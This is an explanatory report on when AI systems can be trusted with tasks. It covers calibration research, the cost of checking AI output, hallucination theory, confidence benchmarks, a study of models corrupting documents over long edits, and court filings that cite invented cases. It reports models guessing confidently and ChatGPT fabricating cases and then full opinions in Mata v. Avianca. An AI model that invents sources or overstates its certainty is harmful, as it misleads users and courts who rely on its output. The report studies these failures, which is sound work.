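# Which AI Systems Can Be Trusted with Which Tasks, and When People Must Supervise Them

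## What it means to trust an AI system with a task

Research on trust in automation began with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, and now covers artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers study how much people should rely on a machine that sometimes fails, and how much they actually do. Generative AI, which produces open-ended text, code or images, has made this an everyday question. Most systems that write are large language models (LLMs), which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and so do most AI agents, which use software tools and take actions over many steps. A narrow system, by contrast, does one fixed task, such as scoring a mammogram for signs of cancer.

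Much of the field's vocabulary comes from two works. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See asked what leads people to do either. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always follow from trust. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

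Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. In practice, this means relying on a system for a task as much as its reliability on that task warrants. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting or not using output that is right, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers that could have improved their work.

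Automation bias, a narrower idea than overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* traces the idea to Parasuraman and Riley. A person who accepts a false answer with no contrary evidence at hand has overrelied on the system but has not shown automation bias. The distinction matters for remedies because more evidence helps only people who will use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

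### A system, a task and a setting

In these terms, the question "Can AI be trusted?" has no answer because it leaves out the task. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that follows the abilities of a machine's particular functions rather than one overall impression of it. They use "temporal specificity" for trust that changes as the situation changes the machine's abilities. Both apply to chatbots. The same program may reword an email well and invent a court decision a minute later, and a user who believes the court decision because the email was good is trusting without functional specificity.

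Trust also depends on the setting, even when the system and the task stay the same. The same mistake in a machine translation can do far more harm in a surgical consent form than in a menu. A bilingual nurse can spot the mistake in seconds, but a patient who reads only one of the languages cannot. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to AI agents, lists the features of a task that bear on the decision to delegate it, including criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easy the result is to check) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects). It concludes that no fixed level of oversight suits every task.

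### The arithmetic of delegation

These features together determine when checking an AI system's output is worthwhile. Suppose the system gets a task wrong with probability p, and each error that takes effect causes a loss L. Someone who uses the output unchecked loses pL per task on average. The verification cost c is the time, money and skill needed to check one output, whether or not it contains an error. The detection rate d is the share of the system's errors that the checker catches. Since the remaining errors still take effect, the average cost per task with checking is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking therefore saves pdL − c per task on average, so it is worthwhile when c is less than pdL, the average loss it prevents.

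Take an error rate of 2%, a loss of 5,000 dollars per error and a check that costs 20 dollars.

| Arrangement | Cost of the check | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Check with d = 80% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Check with d = 20% | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A checker who catches four in five errors reduces the cost from 100 dollars to 40, but one who catches only one in five leaves it at 100. Human review is therefore little assurance unless we know what share of the errors the reviewer catches.

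Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on how often the system makes errors. If this check catches 80% of errors, it costs more than it saves once the system's error rate drops below 0.5%. If each error costs 50,000 dollars, that threshold falls to 0.05%. Review can still be worthwhile for a more reliable system, because people tend to give such systems more consequential work.

The formula describes direct supervision, in which a qualified person reviews each output before it takes effect. In an after-the-fact audit, a person reviews some or all outputs once they have taken effect. This is often cheaper, but part of the loss may already have happened by then.

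The formula leaves out several things, and false alarms are the easiest to add. Suppose the good reviewer in the example also rejects 5% of correct outputs. Over 10,000 tasks, the reviewer stops 160 of the 200 errors but also 490 correct outputs, so about three in four objections are mistaken and lead to correct work being redone. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead to disuse, often because whoever set the alarm didn't consider how rare the fault was.

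The formula works badly for irreversible harm. A certain loss of $100 and a one-in-fifty chance of losing $5,000 have the same average, and treating them as equal is reasonable for a firm that handles thousands of invoices but not when the loss is a life. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish drafting an email, which can still be reconsidered, from sending it, which they class with making financial trades and deleting databases. They want stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions like these, whatever the average loss.

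The formula also covers only one task at a time. If 10,000 people each face an independent 2% chance of a 5,000-dollar error, about 200 of them will lose a total of roughly a million dollars. If they all use one model, and there is a 2% chance that a single flaw causes the error for everyone and otherwise it affects no one, the expected loss is still a million dollars, but there is now a 2% chance of losing 50 million at once. Comparing answers would not reveal the error, because all the users would have the same wrong answer.

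The last option is to do the work oneself. If a person can finish the task for 30 dollars' worth of time, with an error rate of 0.1%, the expected cost is 35 dollars, less than the 40 dollars for even the well-checked machine. Tomašev and colleagues likewise note that in high-stakes work, the overhead of monitoring may make a human cheaper. People do not always make this comparison. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies three causes of bad choices between manual and automated work, including failing to notice that both are available and misjudging what each is worth.

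### Why generative models are harder to judge

All of this assumes that somebody knows p, which is realistic for a narrow system. Its output is a score or a label, so testers can run it on a few thousand past cases with known outcomes and count the mistakes. The result holds as long as new cases come from the same kind of source and nobody changes the system.

A generative model is much harder to test. Its output is open-ended, so an answer may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the tenth matters. A hallucination, which is plausible content that is false or has no source, reads just like the true sentences around it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) points out that training does not preserve a link between what a model writes and where it learned it, so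 users have to verify the output themselves. The paper also explains that each reply involves small random variation, so the same request can produce different answers.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A question phrased unlike anything in the training text can also cause mistakes on easy material. They suggest, for example, that some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A test score earned with one phrasing is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will perform with a customer's phrasing. A company can also replace the model behind a product without telling its users, so an error rate from March may not describe the model they are using in June.

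*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language account of the same research, shows how much a change of model can matter. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The two models had similar accuracy overall, but when the newer one gave an answer, it was right nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter for o4-mini.

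### Why the models guess

The explanation that Kalai and colleagues offer has two parts, one for each stage of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. They compare the job of producing valid statements with the apparently easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's own probabilities can serve as a judge of this kind: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. If that judge makes many mistakes, the model will also generate many errors. Writing err for the share of generated statements that are errors and e for the judge's misclassification rate, they prove that

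err ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at the chosen threshold. The two correction terms are often small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So where the judge is poor, errors must follow, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

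The judge does worst on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For these facts, the theory predicts that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier findings that fabrication becomes more likely as a concept becomes rarer in the training data. It notes that law and medicine are full of rare terms, and that people consult models in those fields because they lack the expertise. These people therefore tend to ask questions for which p is high and their own d is low.

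The theorem covers models that have just finished pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that later training doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" more often because of how developers score them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

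They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability q of being right is then q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q exceeds t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so giving an answer that is less than 90% likely to be right lowers the expected score.

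This is more an argument about incentives than a measurement of them, and test scores are unlikely to be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human raters whose preferences steer later training. They often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences will sound more confident than it should. The two accounts are compatible. On both, an answer's confident tone comes partly from training, so it is poor evidence that the answer is true.

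### What a model's confidence is worth

If a model's stated confidence were reliable, users could check only the doubtful answers. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. Tests of 2026 models show that some are close to calibrated but many are not.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compared twelve leading models on chemistry questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time, with a mean confidence of 83.8%. Many others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, had a mean confidence of 99% or 100% but accuracies between 56% and 72%. The paper promotes its own training method as a solution, which is an incentive to emphasize the bad cases, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

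*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar split between two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 for nearly every answer. Those answers had a mean confidence of about 98, but about 82% of them were right. A user who checked only the answers with confidence below 90 would have checked almost none, and more than one in six of the unchecked answers would have been wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the test's "clean" version and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

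The latest model does not always give the most accurate probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. But Flash-Lite scored worst of all, behind models from the previous generation, even though it was one of Google's most recent models in the study.

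Even good calibration may be of limited use. A model that is right on 80% of questions and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people choose which answers to check. That requires higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an earlier study's average AUROC of 0.79 across thirty pairings of models and tasks. It also works through a case in which a well-calibrated model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers when it uses its confidence to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

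The same limit appears in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. This ranking can help people decide which attempts to read first, but it is far too unreliable to justify leaving any unread.

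### What users make of it

Most users never see a probability for a model's answer, so they judge it from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this, with 301 participants in the United States. Participants read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probability for its answer, which participants could not see.

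People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The exact figures will not carry over to current products, because the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old and the researchers chose questions on which the models were often unsure. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, although so do many people who consult a chatbot.

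More hopefully, when the explanation opened with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", people lowered their estimates accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matched such phrases to the model's internal probability that its answer was correct. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. A user who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another source for a better one.

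In the multiple-choice experiments, 82% of the participants' answers agreed with the model's. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so overriding it slightly reduced accuracy. A check by someone who does not know the subject therefore takes time and can also make the results worse, because the checker may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

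### Three grounds for reliance

The most direct way to get better grounds for trusting an AI system's output than its fluency is to check it oneself. This requires the skill to recognise an error, and a check that is less trouble than the errors it would catch. A user without the skill can have a qualified person or a tool do the checking. Tools suit some work much better than other work. Tomašev and colleagues describe mathematical proofs and formally verified code as open to "trustless" delegation, because the result can be checked without trusting the system that produced it. Open-ended research, they write, needs either a trusted worker or expensive human oversight.

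The remaining ground is delegated trust, which means relying on a system because a competent group has assessed it, without assessing it oneself. People already trust professionals this way. Lee and See note that the public trusts engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, usually without knowing anything about the individual. Delegated trust requires the least of the user among the three grounds, and it is the only one open to someone who can neither judge an output nor pay a person who can. The user must still decide which group to trust, an old problem in the philosophy of expertise, and the group's assessment applies only to the version, task and setting it examined.

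## A test of long editing jobs in 52 professional fields

Much office work consists of changing an existing file, such as splitting a ledger by category, converting its amounts into euros, or putting the entries back in date order. Someone who gives such a job to an AI system wants it to make the change and leave everything else alone. Checking that everything else is intact is harder than checking the change, because a wrong amount looks like any other. Finding it means comparing the whole file with the old version, which can take as long as doing the edit by hand.

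*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) measures how much large language models damage documents during long editing jobs. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography, textile patterns and music notation. After 20 editing instructions, the three best models had lost or spoiled about 25% of a document's content on average.

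### How the test works

Scoring an edited document normally requires an expert to write the correct version first. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing each instruction with its reverse. In one test, the first instruction is to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. The second is to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. Each instruction is given in a fresh session, so the model cannot look back at the original when it merges the files.

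A full run has ten of these round trips, or 20 instructions. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back after k instructions, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply. Writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does nothing, and neither does listing the ingredients in another order. A loss of 25% is therefore a loss on a scale made for each field, and does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

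The documents are real, taken from the internet, and 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material it does not need, much like what a real work folder would contain. For the ledger, this includes the organisation's chart of accounts and its expense reimbursement policy.

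A model that does only part of an edit has less to undo, so this method may score it too highly. To see how common partial edits were, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. Models attempted all or part of the instruction in about 94% of the steps, but only part of it in about 17%. The published scores may therefore be somewhat too high. They also measure only whether content survives, so a high score does not prove that the model split the ledger in a way an accountant would accept.

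### Results by model and by field

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models from six developers. The table gives scores for six of them.

| Model | After 2 instructions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 (OpenAI) | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
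| GPT 4o (OpenAI) | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost level after one round trip but almost 16 points apart after ten, so anyone who tries out a system on only a couple of edits before adopting it could misjudge how it performs on longer jobs.

Scores varied widely between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 instructions. Python was the only field in which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 preserving the files without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. In more than 80% of model-field pairings, the document lost at least 20% of its content.

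Models generally did well on code, database schemas and other files with a repetitive structure, such as records of molecules and chess games. They did worse on earnings statements, music notation, recipes and fiction. After a single round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% in science and engineering, 95.6% in code and configuration, 94.4% in creative work and media, 91.5% in structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9% in everyday documents. How hard a file is for people to edit is a poor guide to how well a model will edit it. Models generally did better on molecular data than on recipes, though most people would find the molecular data much harder to edit.

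The kind of edit also mattered, though less. Models did slightly worse on jobs that reorganise the whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting entries into classes, than on local changes to the text. Jobs that combined several operations were harder still. GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0% on edits that needed one operation and 82.6% on those that needed five. In a small side experiment with pictures, the best image-editing models scored only about 30% after 20 instructions.

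These scores are already old. The score at the end of a run rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4, and no DELEGATE-52 scores appear to be public for models released since the spring of 2026. Other tests are only loosely comparable. GDP.xlsx, for example, tests reasoning over professional spreadsheets, but it scores the answers a model draws from a workbook, not whether the model leaves the workbook intact. On that test, the *DAYJOB* page of Surge AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 22.9%.

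*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests whether office-editing systems preserve the file they work on. It includes 50 easy tasks for WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex. On each of the first four, Codex scored 90 out of 100 and failed the strict check, while the other two scored 100. On three later tasks, Doubao scored 10 and the others scored 100. Even among easy tasks, then, the system that deserves trust can change from one task to the next.

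### What made the damage worse

Scores were lower on longer documents, and the gap grew as the model carried out more instructions. Laban and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on versions of the same documents cut to different lengths. After two instructions, it scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of 10,000. After 20 instructions, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 7,500 words, which is not long for a contract or an annual report.

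Irrelevant material also did more harm in longer runs. Removing it raised GPT 5.4's score by less than half a point after two instructions but by about six points after 20. Scores kept falling as models carried out more instructions, although the losses slowed. In runs of 100 instructions, no model's score levelled off, and GPT 5.4 ended just below 60%.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running Python, and all four did worse, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. This is surprising because a model without tools has to write out the whole document again for every edit, and may change something by accident each time, while a model with tools can run code or replace a single line. But the models often didn't use the tools this way. Even GPT 5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits, and mostly wrote out the files itself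 for the rest. Working with tools also meant reading two to five times as much text, and models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

This part of the paper drew objections, and the team replied in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published by Microsoft Research. The team calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and points out that it used a simplified set of tools. They argue that commercial products can reduce the damage with checking loops and software made for a particular field. That is plausible, since a program built to check ledgers can reject an invalid one. But the note includes no measurements of such products, and Microsoft sells them. Buyers could reasonably ask the vendor for a preservation score on the kind of file they use.

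### How errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the job. Its chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, or about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. To have a 98% chance of finishing 20 steps without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A success rate that sounds excellent for a single request may therefore be inadequate for a week of delegated work.

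The formula assumes that each step carries the same independent risk and that nobody repairs anything along the way. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 lost less content than the formula predicts. It kept 94.3% of the content over its first round trip. At that rate, it would have kept about 56% after ten round trips, but it kept 71.5%.

Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference. Most documents in the test have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips repeat earlier ones. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single pair ten times, its final score was about 87%, compared with 67% for a mixture of pairs on the same documents. Once a model has simplified a file to suit one kind of edit, repeating that edit seems to do little further harm, but a new kind of edit can introduce new kinds of errors. Laban and colleagues suspect that scores would have been even lower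 with ten different edits. An office assistant who gets a different request every day is closer to that case than to the one they tested.

Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered a document's score by at least ten points, and these failures account for about 80% of the total damage. By the end of a run, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had gone through at least one critical failure, compared with 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. Typically, several edits go almost perfectly before one wrecks a section, rather than each edit making the document slightly worse. Five good edits in a row are therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be good, particularly if it is a new kind of request.

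A better model's errors may be harder to notice. For weaker models such as GPT 4o, over 70% of the loss was missing content, which a user might notice because the file has shrunk. Missing content accounted for only about a quarter of the loss with the two Claude models, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting the entries before and after an edit would reveal missing entries but not wrong ones, so for a ledger one would also want to compare the totals.

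The paper gives some reason for caution about handing the comparison to another model. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely a damaged document matched the original in meaning. When the two documents were of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the purpose-built programs, and it tended to rate damaged documents too highly. A model told to list every difference, entry by entry, might do better than one asked for a single rating, but until someone measures its detection rate, no one can work out how much such a check would save.

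### Reading a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, instead times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours for 80%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough.

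If a model ran the same risk of failure in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The actual figure is 3 hours, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard, and that the model fails some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones. Neither horizon is much help in judging work that has to be right 99% of the time. If the risk were constant, an 80% horizon of 3 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about eight minutes, but this extrapolates well beyond what METR measured.

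A time horizon is most useful for deciding whether to delegate when failures are easy to notice and do little harm. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests may accept a 50% chance of saving two days' work, because a failed attempt wastes little more than the time it takes to run the tests. The same odds would be useless to an accountant who can't tell a correct ledger from a faulty one without redoing it. DELEGATE-52 is more relevant to the accountant because it estimates what happens to the rest of the file when nobody checks it between steps.

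METR's tasks come mostly from software, and DELEGATE-52 also found models most dependable on code. This helps explain why METR credits models with days of work while DELEGATE-52 found that they could not safely edit a recipe. It would be a mistake to apply a time horizon measured on programming tasks to an earnings statement. Because the damage tends to come in large, sudden losses, one easy precaution for documents of that kind is to keep the version from before each major reorganisation and check the file straight afterwards, while there is still a good copy to return to.

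### Whether users notice the unevenness

The common name for this pattern, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks, with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a task the researchers chose to be outside those abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

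GPT-4 is now obsolete, and current models may well solve the task it failed. Models have improved, but their abilities are still uneven, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in 11 of the 52 fields. The experiment also did not establish how people form expectations of a system that does many jobs.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied 240 participants, who made 7,200 decisions in total. Each person worked with what appeared to be one AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers had scripted the system's outputs to set its accuracy on each task at a level typical for that kind of work. For every item, participants either accepted the system's output or acted on their own. They also estimated the system's accuracy, and the researchers compared the changes in these estimates with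 those required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

One way to apply the rule is to treat a belief as a tally of imagined past results. For example, a user might finish the grammar task believing that the system is right 90% of the time, and start travel planning with that belief counted as ten results, nine right and one wrong. If the system then gets five of ten travel questions right, the tally becomes 14 right out of 20, so the user should now believe that the system is right 70% of the time. A user who moves only half that far ends up at 80%.

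Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next three to four points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task with an estimate of 90% instead of 60% would start the travel planning task nine to twelve points higher, before seeing any of its results.

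Biswas and colleagues' standard of rationality, under which users judge a system afresh for each task, seems too strict. A model that does one job well is often better generally, so a user who knows nothing else about it may be sensible to let its performance on one task slightly influence what they expect on the next. This becomes a problem when the system is much weaker at the new task and the user is slow to find out. Participants in the experiment saw how the system performed as they went along, but a person who doesn't notice that it has introduced an error into their ledger gets no such feedback, and so has no reason to revise their belief.

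People's beliefs about the system's accuracy were the main influence on whether they delegated. The role of self-confidence is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports that more confident people relied on the system less than others with the same beliefs about its accuracy, but the introduction reports no such effect. People who generally tended to trust automation began with higher estimates of the system's accuracy. So did people who knew more about AI, which is some evidence against the idea that education alone will make users cautious. The experiment covers only single decisions to accept or reject, and people who revise a draft with a chatbot over an hour may learn about its weaknesses differently.

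### Showing users how reliable a system is on each task

If users carry one impression of a system from task to task, a product could show them a separate estimate for each task. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a way to do this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. A program sorts the prompts into 30 types by meaning, then calculates how often each model wins and how often voters declare a tie within each type.

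The system would show the user how it classified the request by task type and let the user correct it. It would then send the request to the model with the highest win rate for that type. If ties are common for that type, which Gu takes as a sign of uncertainty, the system would add safeguards such as a clarifying question or a second model to audit the answer. It would also tell the user why it chose that model, and log the choice in case something went wrong later.

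The evidence that these cues carry useful information is weak. In Gu's test, knowing the type of task raised accuracy in predicting the outcome of a vote from 54.1% to 54.8%, and reduced the error in predicting a prompt's difficulty by about 4%. Gu did not test the cues on users, so nobody knows yet whether they would improve users' decisions.

A more basic problem is that votes record which answer people preferred. Voters may be no better able to spot an error than the user, and a long explanation may reassure them, as it did the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. A high win rate shows only that a model beat its rivals, which may all be poor at the task. A tie could mean that both answers were good, both were bad, or both contained the same mistake.

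The votes concern single replies too, so they don't measure how well a system handles the twentieth edit to a file. A preservation score for each type of document would be a better cue. DELEGATE-52 shows that such a score is feasible in fields where a program can split a document into parts and compare them. The score would not cover open-ended writing, planning or correspondence, and a vendor would have to rerun the test whenever it changed the model or the tools the model uses.

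## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers keep filing AI-written briefs that cite court decisions that don't exist. In the United States and many other countries, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation gives the name of the case and the volume and page where the decision appears, so anyone with access to the reports can look it up. This should make a legal brief one of the easier kinds of AI-written text to check, and courts required the lawyer who signs a brief to check it even before lawyers used AI.

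The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions on such filings, the lawyers stood by the cases when the airline and the judge questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge imposed a 5,000-dollar penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

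The judge attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then loaded the fake case's full text into their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed the text within days, but until then a lawyer checking the citation there could have found the invented case. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison guessed that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. By May 2025, he was calling that guess naive (Willison, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025).

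### What the count measures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the HEC Paris business school, maintains the database. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed a download of it. A case qualifies if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, a choice he describes as a judgment call. An entry may record nothing worse than a warning. Of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer, only 116 record a professional sanction.

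People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 39%. The rest involve expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford whom Willison quotes, is not surprised by the 59% figure, because most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and AI tools are free or cheap. The split does not show which group is more careful, because nobody knows how many filings each prepares with AI.

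For the same reason, the total is not an error rate. The number of entries is roughly N × p × r, where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, p is the share that contain invented material, and r is the share of those that a court notices and writes about. The database gives only the product. If American courts catch half of the filings with invented material, there have been about 3,000 such filings, and if they catch one in fifty, about 75,000. Even if we knew r, we would still need N to calculate p.

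Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) argues that an earlier total of 719 was a tiny fraction of American litigation, but that the invented cases courts miss are the most dangerous. Lists of detected cases also differ. In early June 2026, by UNC Law Library's count, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would improve the count of detected cases but leave N and r unknown. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a better estimate of how common the problem is.

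The total is growing, but the pace may have levelled off. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took the American figures for each year from the database: 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025, and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July. The database gained about 3.2 American cases a day between early June and late July, and about 3.4 a day from then until 10 October. Both rates are more than double the 2025 average of 1.4 a day, but the second is only slightly higher than the first. A steady pace could mean that lawyers have become more careful while more of them use AI. It could also mean that judges have tired of writing about the problem, or that Charlotin can add only a limited number of cases a week.

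The database also sorts errors by type. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, so even the most famous example of invented cases had many less obvious errors.

### Three rounds of AI review

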